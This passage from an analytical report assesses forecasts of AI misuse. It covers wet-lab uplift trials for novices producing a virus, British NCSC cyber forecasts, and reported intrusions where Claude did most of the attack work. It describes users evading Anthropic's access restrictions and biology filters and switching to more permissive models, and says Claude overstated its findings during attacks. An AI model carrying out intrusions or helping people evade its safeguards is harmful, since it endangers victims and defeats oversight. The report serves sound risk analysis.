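| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was wider, at 80 percent against 62.5 percent, and was significant. The AI group also finished growing its cells about six days sooner. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

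In an analysis not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so a small benefit is more likely than none, but a very large one is unlikely. Zhang and colleagues had found a fourfold advantage on computer-based problems, but much of it apparently disappeared when people had to do the work by hand.

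So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to show much more. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI raised the true success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance if AI raised it to about 17 percent.

Other people had also expected more from the beginners. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The respondents included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, expecting 30 and 40 percent.

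### Unskilled hands or weak models

One explanation for the result is that beginners lacked practical skill, which no chatbot could give them. Biologists often call this tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing the work. If lack of skill is the main obstacle, the threat model was wrong about how far advice can take an amateur, and better advice will not change much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees, also describes skill rather than knowledge as "often the primary barrier" for an untrained person.

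Several of Active Site's findings fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used chatbots most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

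The not-yet explanation is that the mid-2025 models gave poor advice, and that the beginners might have succeeded with better advice. Active Site's researchers had noticed that the chatbots often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, the only task on which the AI group did worse.

Over half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, far more than Active Site had expected, and this was the task where AI seemed to help most. It depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, so it should be among the hardest to learn from a screen. These results are hard to square with the view that practical skill is the whole problem. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience is weak protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They and their co-authors at SecureBio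 have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. But an attacker has to complete every step, and about 94 percent of the trial's participants did not complete three.

Participants may also have used the models badly. All of them had four hours of training with chatbots before the trial, but 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. A photograph of a failed experiment might have got them better advice. If poor use of the models was the obstacle, uplift could grow as people learn to use AI, even with the same models. This would be the slow-adoption explanation applied to a single laboratory.

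### The 56 people who had chosen correctly

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders, 2026), a reanalysis of the DNA task based on the AI group's chat logs and laboratory notebooks. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose DNA pieces from a set and decide how to join them. A chatbot should be able to help with this part because it requires no manual skill.

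In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Of those 56, only 12 went on to make the correct DNA. The other 44 appeared to have known what to do but failed at the lab work, as one would expect if practical skill were the obstacle.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had combined the wrong pieces, while another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The 12 successes came from the remaining 29 people, whose approach could have worked. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent implied by the original count.

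This removes some of the best evidence for the practical-skill explanation. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had an approach that could not have worked however skilled they were. In the chat logs, the models also often gave bad advice. The other 17 people had a workable approach and still failed, so problems at the bench were still common.

The 41 percent figure is probably too high as an estimate for the whole group. People who chose the right pieces may have been more careful than the others, and might have done better at the bench for the same reason. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can know whether the people with a bad plan would also have failed with a good one. The counts also cover only the AI group, so without the same count for the internet group, we can't tell whether chatbots made choosing the pieces harder or easier than web searches did.

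If good advice had led all 60 people to a workable approach and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have made the correct DNA. That is 32 percent of the AI group, compared with 18 percent of the internet-only group. But the main outcome was completing all three tasks, and only 18 percent of the AI group produced the virus. Unless better advice or the time saved had also helped people produce the virus, no more than 18 percent could have completed all three.

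Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions much better, which matters because beginners tend to write them. They concluded that future trials "could find greater uplift". That inference is reasonable, but nobody in their study tested the new advice in a laboratory, and a beginner could misunderstand it, ignore it or mishandle the sample.

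### Other tests of biological skill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had reported much larger effects than Active Site's. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. AISI published the finding in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It concerns written protocols, and the beginners in Active Site's trial had shown how much can go wrong between a protocol and a finished sample.

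UK AISI also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This does not necessarily contradict Active Site's result, because success with AI shows uplift only if people without it succeed less often. In Active Site's trial, five people completed all three core tasks without AI.

More recent results are mixed. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported that AISI had found models getting better at biology questions but still struggling to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. Many of Active Site's participants failed at similar work. But the trial involved choosing from a set of ready-made pieces, which is easier than designing a whole plasmid, so newer models could fix the mistakes made in the trial and still fail AISI's test.

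SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared AI agents with PhD biologists. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but the agents' results were less consistent on tasks that required creativity. Most of the work in Active Site's trial is well documented, which is a reason to expect newer models to help with it.

Beginners also need someone to tell them what to do when an experiment fails, and models may still be poor at that. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely made the right choice. A one-sentence hint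 often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice wouldn't know which hint to give. However, these decisions were in drug discovery and genomics, and are probably harder than most that a beginner faces when following a standard procedure.

### What a repeat would find

The practical-skill explanation and the not-yet explanation predict different results from the same experiment. If weak models held novices back in 2025, novices who repeat the tasks with 2026 models should do clearly better than novices with only the internet. If a lack of practical skill held them back, the two groups should again get similar results. No other evidence on biological misuse tests the two explanations as directly, since waiting for an attack is unsafe and higher scores on written tests are consistent with both.

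The 2025 trial makes the test possible because it measured how often beginners succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. One of the trial's co-authors made this point in a 2026 article for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and suggested a gap of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. A repeat with the same number of people would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap that large in the main outcome.

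The forecasters expect a much smaller change. Parry and colleagues report that, after learning the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11 percent by 2030. A trial would need more than 500 people in each group to have the same four-in-five chance of distinguishing 11 percent from 6.6 percent. If the forecasters are right, a repeat of the original size will probably find no statistically significant difference, even if AI has started to help.

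They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published the reanalysis, which might have raised them. The reanalysis also suggests a more sensitive measure, the success rate on the DNA task. If bad advice was the main problem with that task, the rate should rise well above 16 percent with newer models, perhaps towards the 32 percent calculated above. A repeat trial of the same size would have a somewhat better than even chance of detecting that difference. Anyone who believes the not-yet explanation could commit to this prediction before a new trial begins.

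Active Site is committed to repeating the study but does not appear to have published a second trial by early December 2026. Transformer wrote in February that leading AI companies were "reportedly investing" in laboratory trials. The METR article's author wants one about every six months, because companies released four new leading models while the first trial was running. That trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. The author thought a lack of skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than the money, which is plausible, since leading developers spend far more than $1.9 million on training a model. To count towards Amodei's forecast, a repeat would need to use models that existed by July 2026.

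A positive result would still support only the first half of the not-yet explanation, that the capability was missing in 2025. Active Site supplied the materials and the laboratory, and its participants had no reason to hurt anyone. The forecasters took this into account when they estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they saw the trial's result. For a hypothetical repeat in which 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, their median was 0.7 percent, roughly double their estimate before they saw the result.

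National security experts sound more worried. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported on a survey of more than 100 of them, in which 70 percent said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. That figure is hard to compare with the numbers above because it combines experts who think AI already increases the risk with those who only expect it to.

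### Anthropic's five cases

Beginners are only some of the people who might misuse AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the five cases Panjabi discussed, in which scientists used Claude for biological work that could support a weapons programme. In all five, users had got around Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use its models.

| Subject of the research | What Claude did | What Anthropic's biology filter did |
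|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus, with work planned at a military institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
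| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue and design software | Left the work largely unimpeded |
| Bacterial and other toxins | Helped redesign them on a computer and write progress reports | Left the work largely unimpeded |

Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Research on how a virus evades the immune system can lead to a vaccine or to a worse virus, and the venom project was looking for painkillers, among other drugs. Some details look suspicious, such as the toxin scientist telling Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. But a scientist in a country without legal access to Claude has an ordinary reason to hide where their requests come from. When Anthropic examined 30 days of use linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most in ordinary civilian science.

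Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before their release, called them "chilling examples" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more cautious. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* repeats his remarks that nobody had announced a plan to build a weapon and kill everybody, and that the situation was "incredibly nuanced". Klein's caution fits the published evidence better, because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders have little basis for judging anyone's purpose.

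None of these people was a novice, so the cases can't settle the argument over Active Site's trial, but they are more informative about safeguards. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic judged that its weaker models had mostly provided clerical help. In the chikungunya case, the scientists reached Claude through an unauthorised platform whose operator regained access within days of a ban. The operator also began using another company's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. One company's filters can therefore limit the help its own models give, but they do much less to stop a determined user from getting help elsewhere.

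Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists want this kind of help, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It also said tests had clearly shown that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help an expert with dangerous research. Anthropic said it could no longer give that assurance for the models it was offering in September 2026.

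## Forecasts of AI cyberattacks, 2023–2024

Forecasts about AI and hacking should be easier to check against events than forecasts about biological attacks, because criminals break into computers every day, while biological attacks are so rare that even a decade without one proves little. Two British forecasts from 2023 and 2024 also combined an end date with a published scale of probabilities, which the biological warnings of those years did not. Most of the warnings that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 were much less precise.

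### Malware written by a chatbot

On 6 January 2023, the security company Check Point reported that criminals were already using ChatGPT to write malicious software. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) describes three posts on underground forums from the second half of December. One person shared a program for stealing files. Another shared an encryption script that somebody could turn into ransomware after fixing its errors. A third offered to show how to build an illegal marketplace, but the posted code only looked up cryptocurrency prices.

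The researchers called these tools "pretty basic". They wrote that many criminals using the technology had "no development skills at all", but a few posts are weak evidence for that claim, and they considered one of the posters technically minded. They thought it was "only a matter of time" before more sophisticated attackers made better use of AI, but did not say when.

In *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier judged that the chatbot's code "isn't that good, but it's a start", and that it mattered because it gave unskilled hackers new abilities. David C and Paul J, two technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), were less worried about those hackers. In *ChatGPT and large language models*, published on 14 March, they saw only a "low risk" of a lesser-skilled attacker writing highly capable malware. They thought experts could save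 time by using a chatbot for simple jobs but were still better off writing complex code themselves. They expected this to change as the models improved. They had therefore said in advance which capability was still missing, but the only timeframe they gave was "the near term".

Europol, the European Union's police agency, sounded more alarmed two weeks later. Its *ChatGPT* (2023) came out of workshops in which Europol's experts looked for criminal uses of the chatbot. They found many in the GPT-3.5 version, and all of them still worked when the experts tried them again on the new GPT-4. Europol acknowledged that everything ChatGPT told a criminal was freely available on the internet. It thought the chatbot made this information much easier to find and use, but did not measure how much easier.

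Europol's warning about phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to get passwords or money, mainly concerned the present, since Europol considered such uses "already worryingly sophisticated". It described the malware tools as "still quite simple" and based its "grim outlook" on improvements it expected "in the coming years". The sentence that appears in Reuters' *Europol sounds alarm about criminal use of ChatGPT, sees grim outlook* (2023) lacks even that vague time frame.

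### BlackBerry's survey

In February 2023, BlackBerry, which by then sold security software, published the results of a January survey by the polling company OnePoll of 1,500 IT decision-makers in North America, Britain and Australia. BlackBerry's *ChatGPT May Already Be Used in Nation State Cyberattacks* (2023) reports that 51 percent predicted a successful cyberattack "credited to ChatGPT" within a year. *IT Leaders Predict ChatGPT-Enabled Cyberattacks Are Imminent* (2023), a post by BlackBerry's technology chief, adds that 78 percent expected one within two years.

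Those deadlines were January 2024 and January 2025. The percentages are shares of respondents rather than probabilities, so they don't show how confident any respondent was. BlackBerry also had an interest in the result because it sold AI-driven security. It reported that 82 percent of respondents planned to invest in such products.

The majority turned out to be right, at least on a literal reading. On 20 November 2023, according to the Global Times, a company in Hangzhou, China, told police that ransomware had disabled its systems. The attackers wanted about $20,000 in cryptocurrency. The South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT-aided ransomware in China results in four arrests* reports that four suspects admitted "optimising the program with the help of ChatGPT". If disabling the systems counts as success, a successful attack was credited to ChatGPT about ten months after the survey.

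But the suspects also admitted to writing the ransomware, scanning for weaknesses and breaking in, and nobody established whether they would have failed without the chatbot. The respondents had predicted that ChatGPT would get credit for an attack, which is much easier than predicting how much it would help. They had not predicted the size of the attack either, so their forecast had a clear deadline but was of little use to a security manager deciding what to prepare for.

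### The British paper on risks to 2025

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* had a much broader scope. It was published on 25 October 2023 with a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit, and the UK government (2023) noted that the paper did not represent its policy. Its analysts judged digital risks, including cyberattacks and fraud, the most likely to materialise and the most damaging before 2025. In July 2023, Amodei had told the Senate to concentrate on biology and had only suspected that hacking might carry similar risks.

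The analysts expected generative AI to amplify existing threats more than create new ones. They thought it would "almost certainly" let less sophisticated attackers do things they couldn't do before. They also judged it "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025".

Such words have fixed meanings in British intelligence work. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines them on a scale that analysts call the probability yardstick.

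| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because exact figures would make their judgements look more precise than they are. The yardstick gives a rough probability range for each term. "Unlikely to fully automate computer hacking" means that the analysts saw a chance of between one in four and one in three that AI would do so by 2025. Of ten separate forecasts with that label, about three should come true, so a single one coming true would be weak evidence that the analysts had misjudged the odds. An "almost certain" forecast should fail no more than about one time in twenty, so a failure would be much stronger evidence of misjudgement.

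Some of the paper's judgements don't use the scale. The analysts wrote that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using generative AI to create novel malware. This presumably means less likely than in their other uses of generative AI, but the wording doesn't give a probability.

The end date is also ambiguous. The analysts wrote "by 2025" and "to 2025", but they also described the period as "the next 18 months", which would end in April 2025. The period could therefore end on 1 January, in April or on 31 December 2025. The choice matters because the first reports of largely AI-driven intrusions came during that year.

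### The assessment of January 2024

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, covers the two years to 24 January 2026. The NCSC drew on classified intelligence and public sources, and its main judgement was that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks". The NCSC expected this to come from better versions of existing methods and thought more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025.

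The NCSC also estimated how much AI would help each kind of attacker at each stage of an attack. Its four levels, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift", so "uplift" alone in the table below means more than "moderate uplift".

| Stage of the attack | Most capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
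|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and other attack tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
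| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC's forecast was far more specific than a general warning that AI would help hackers. The NCSC expected beginners to gain most in phishing, where convincing language matters, and nothing in moving through a network. Evidence that beginners had started using chatbots to move through company networks in 2025 would have shown the forecast to be wrong.

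The table and the text do not fully agree. In the text, the NCSC wrote that any limited help with malware, software flaws and movement through networks was "highly likely" to go to attackers who were already capable. In the table, beginners gain more from AI in making malware and other tools than organised criminals do. Perhaps the NCSC was thinking of tools that skilled groups would make with AI and sell to beginners, which it did predict. But if a beginner used AI to write malware, the forecast could be judged right or wrong depending on which part of the assessment was used.

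The whole assessment is also conditional on there being no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years. The NCSC defined transformative AI as an advanced system "with transformative impact on society", which doesn't help anyone decide whether a breakthrough has happened. If AI had turned out much more dangerous than the NCSC expected, the agency could have said that the condition no longer held. But it did state the condition openly and advise readers to keep it under review.

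### What changed in May 2025

The NCSC published its next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025, more than eight months before the old one expired. It builds on that one but does not state whether the earlier judgements were right, though comparing the two shows where the NCSC changed its mind.

| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent and more harmful attacks | Almost certain | Almost certain in the main judgement, highly likely in the detailed text | Kept, perhaps slightly weakened |
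| Better versions of old methods rather than new ones | Expected, with no probability given | Highly likely | Kept |
| Phishing and other deception | The main way AI helps attackers | One of several current uses | Kept, with less emphasis |
| Help for beginners | Mostly with phishing and researching targets | Opportunistic information gathering and disruption, from a low base | Kept |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | AI likely to help, mainly skilled attackers | Highly likely to be the most significant development | Strengthened |
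| Less time to install security fixes | Highly likely | Almost certain | Strengthened |
| Skilled groups spreading AI tools to others | Almost certain | Highly likely | Slightly weakened |
| AI adding to the ransomware threat | Likely | No forecast | Dropped |
| Advanced uses of AI | Unlikely before 2025 | Only the most capable states able to use AI's full potential "in the near-term" | Postponed |

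The greater emphasis on software flaws is the most important change. In 2024 the NCSC expected human expertise to remain essential for finding them. By May 2025 it thought attackers were almost certainly already using AI for this work, and that AI would help skilled attackers find flaws unknown to a program's own developers. This doesn't prove the earlier judgement wrong, because the NCSC had predicted some help for skilled attackers and the newer assessment runs to a later date. But the NCSC had become more concerned, so its 2024 forecast may have been too cautious rather than exaggerated.

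The NCSC had called it "likely" that AI would add to the ransomware threat, but the text of its 2025 assessment does not mention ransomware. This omission is harder to interpret. The NCSC may have thought the point was settled or chosen to write about something else. The old forecast still ran until January 2026, and the omission did not withdraw it.

The January 2024 assessment did not cover full automation, but in October 2023 the government's analysts had thought AI "unlikely" to fully automate hacking by 2025. In May 2025 the NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, were "unlikely to 2027". The probability is the same and the date is two years later, although the NCSC was describing a harder kind of attack. Both groups forecast that the capability would probably not arrive by their date, and the NCSC's statement that skilled attackers would still need to "remain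 in the loop" suggests that the 2023 analysts had been right up to then.

The NCSC also dropped the assumption about breakthroughs and wrote instead that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a 55 to 75 percent chance. Telling readers to expect surprises is honest, but no one can score that forecast without knowing what would count as a surprise.

The NCSC also added judgements, including a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed the same. Like Amodei's condition about guardrails, this condition means the forecast can't be scored if defences improve. Even if they don't, either outcome would be consistent with a "realistic possibility", which means a probability just under 50 percent.

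### Scoring the forecasts

Despite these problems, the British forecasts are much easier to judge than the biological warnings. Unlike Amodei's "substantial risk", the NCSC's terms stand for published ranges of probability. The NCSC also named the groups it expected to benefit and the tasks AI would help them with. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide evidence about each group within two years, whereas testing the biological warnings requires laboratory trials.

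Outsiders still have to take some of the evidence on trust, because the NCSC made the forecasts, collects much of the intelligence about British incidents and can't publish all of it. It could have told readers more about how firm its judgements were. British analysts can rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, separately from likelihood, based on how good their information is and how quickly the situation is changing. Neither NCSC assessment includes this rating, so readers can't tell whether "likely" is based on years of investigation or a few early cases.

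The main judgement of January 2024, that AI will increase the number of attacks, is also the hardest to score, because nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been without AI. In an invented example, police record 1,000 attacks in 2023 and 1,300 in 2025. AI added none if there would have been 1,300 anyway, but it added 400 if a crackdown would otherwise have cut the number to 900.

Real figures change at least this much for other reasons. Risky Biz News' *Ransomware passed $1 billion mark in 2023* reports that ransom payments rose from $567 million in 2022 to more than $1 billion in 2023, before the NCSC's two-year period began. The article attributes the low 2022 total to the war in Ukraine, which had disrupted criminal gangs. However, criminals already had chatbots in 2023, so AI may have contributed to the rise.

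British incident counts also don't isolate AI's effect on attacks. *Joseph Jarnecki Responds to National Cyber Security Centre's Annual Review* (2025) noted a 50 percent rise in "highly significant" incidents over a year. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that the rate of "nationally significant" incidents, a different count, had stayed roughly level since October 2025. The rise doesn't show that AI caused more attacks. AI could also have had an effect while the rate stayed level, because defenders were using it too, and the NCSC had predicted that this would offset some of the damage.

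In 2024, the NCSC offered a poor test of its own forecast, writing that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". By that test, a wave of attacks caused by a war or a new criminal gang would confirm the forecast. The NCSC also did not say how large the increase had to be, so one additional attack due to AI in two years would make the part about volume technically correct. That part is almost certainly correct in this sense, but it deserves little credit because it was so hard to get wrong.

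The NCSC also tended to drop the probabilities when it addressed a wider public. In its January assessment, it wrote that AI would "likely" contribute to the ransomware threat, but in the accompanying press release it wrote that AI was "expected" to increase the threat. Later that year, the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn* described criminals as already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, and then referred to the January assessment, which was a forecast and so couldn't show that this had happened.

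In 2026, the defence think tank RUSI hosted a lecture by Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thought attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale in critical national infrastructure. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* that November said Britain was "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", without "likely" or any other probability. The lecture's forecast is the better one to check in 2028, although "at scale" will need a definition.

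Horne also warned in November of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software companies were fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. The 2024 judgement about volume was about attacks, not the number of flaws found.

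A less prominent forecast in the 2024 assessment would be easier to check. The NCSC thought AI was highly likely to make it harder for defenders to install a security fix before attackers exploit the flaw. Researchers can measure how long defenders have, and by May 2025 the NCSC reported that this interval had "shrunk to days". The interval was already shrinking before the forecast, so a proper test would have required the NCSC to say how much faster it expected the interval to shrink.

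## AI-driven intrusions and vulnerability discovery, 2025–2026

In October 2023, the British government's analysts thought AI unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025. During 2025, companies began describing intrusions in which AI did most of the work, although people still chose the targets and approved the important steps. AI also became much better at finding software flaws, and in April 2026 Anthropic held back a model because of that skill. Counts of cyber extortion have kept rising, but at close to their earlier rate.

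### One criminal and seventeen organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, to steal data and demand money to keep it private. Within a month, the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

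Claude worked inside the victims' networks, helped decide which data to take, and used the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand. Anthropic concluded that one person with AI "can achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team". That claim about uplift has no baseline, because nobody knows how many organisations the same person would have extorted without AI. The criminal gave Claude written instructions on preferred methods, which suggests some experience, so the case is poor evidence against the NCSC's view that beginners would get no help with moving through a network.

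In the same report, Anthropic wrote that people with few technical skills had used Claude to develop ransomware, which would previously have taken years of training, and that one seller was offering AI-written ransomware to other criminals. In January 2023, Check Point had found only "pretty basic" tools.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successes. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent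 of the tactical work, with people intervening at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

Anthropic based that estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and it didn't define a unit of work. Its report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for at most about 14 percent of the working time in either example, which is roughly the share Anthropic estimated for the whole campaign.

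But neither figure includes the work of building the system that gave Claude its tasks. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein called this the hardest part. He thought the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, and said the company had avoided calling it fully automatic because it still needed a human operator. A tenfold saving in labour is serious, but it is available first to people who can build such a system.

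Claude was also unreliable. It often overstated what it had found, and sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic described these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that the errors might explain why the group succeeded against so few of its targets. That is possible, but without a success rate for human teams attacking similar organisations, nobody can tell whether a handful out of 30 is poor. Failures also matter less to an attacker who needs only a tenth of the labour.

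Some security researchers doubted how much the campaign showed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. He added that the techniques were all familiar and that defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with partners. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, credited the company for disclosing the campaign but wrote that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools would have done as well.

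Beaumont's complaint about evidence is stronger than his complaint that the techniques were familiar, because Anthropic never claimed they were new. It wrote that the group relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools, and claimed that AI had run those tools at a scale that used to need a team. Easterly's question about standard tools is relevant to that claim, because security teams automated much of their scanning long before chatbots existed, and Anthropic's percentages don't separate Claude's contribution from that of the tools it ran.

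Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have built something private. She wondered whether they wanted to be noticed. If she is right, the campaign is a poor guide to how such groups operate when they want to stay hidden. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so it would have no record of similar operations run on other models.

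CyberScoop's article opened by saying that Anthropic claimed the group had used Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations", but Anthropic had reported about 30 attempts. Anthropic itself first wrote, mistakenly, that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. It corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

### The cases of 2026

Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that the method used in the Chinese campaign had since spread to "every class of actors we investigated". Software that reproduces much of it had become publicly available. If so, other attackers no longer had to build the hardest part themselves, and the main limit Klein described had lasted less than a year.

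| Case | Targets or victims | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, reported August 2025 | At least 17 organisations, potentially | Worked inside networks, analysed data, suggested ransoms | Directed the operation |
| Chinese espionage, reported November 2025 | About 30 targets, a handful breached | 80–90% of tactical work | Built the system, chose targets, approved key steps |
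| Russian espionage, reported September 2026 | More than 20 targets | Ran much of the operation, including rebuilding tools that security products had detected | Mainly adjusted the instructions |
| Theft through a software provider, reported September 2026 | Data of about 200 of its customers | Nearly all the work | Set targets and reviewed stolen data |

The Russian group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, carried out the thefts from software companies. In one theft, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. These harms are large but fall far short of the mass-casualty events that many of the early warnings were about.

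Anthropic warned that it had selected the most notable cases and that they "aren't typical misuse", so the table shows what some attackers can do with AI but not how many do it. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before these cases, so AI may only have made the thefts faster.

### Google's changing "not yet"

Google's Threat Intelligence Group tracks attackers through their use of Gemini, Google's AI model, and through investigations by Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary. It has assessed the role of AI repeatedly since January 2025, so its reports are the closest thing to a running record.

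According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, that first report found that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had misused Gemini but had failed to develop new techniques. Anvilogic's *Google Unveils State-Sponsored Hackers’ AI Experiments on Gemini* (2025) quotes Google's summary that attackers were finding productivity gains "but not yet developing novel capabilities".

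In November 2025, Google (2025) announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, wrote more cautiously that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware, but her next sentence described a shift from experimentation to wider use. Her two sentences imply different dates for the arrival of AI-driven malware.

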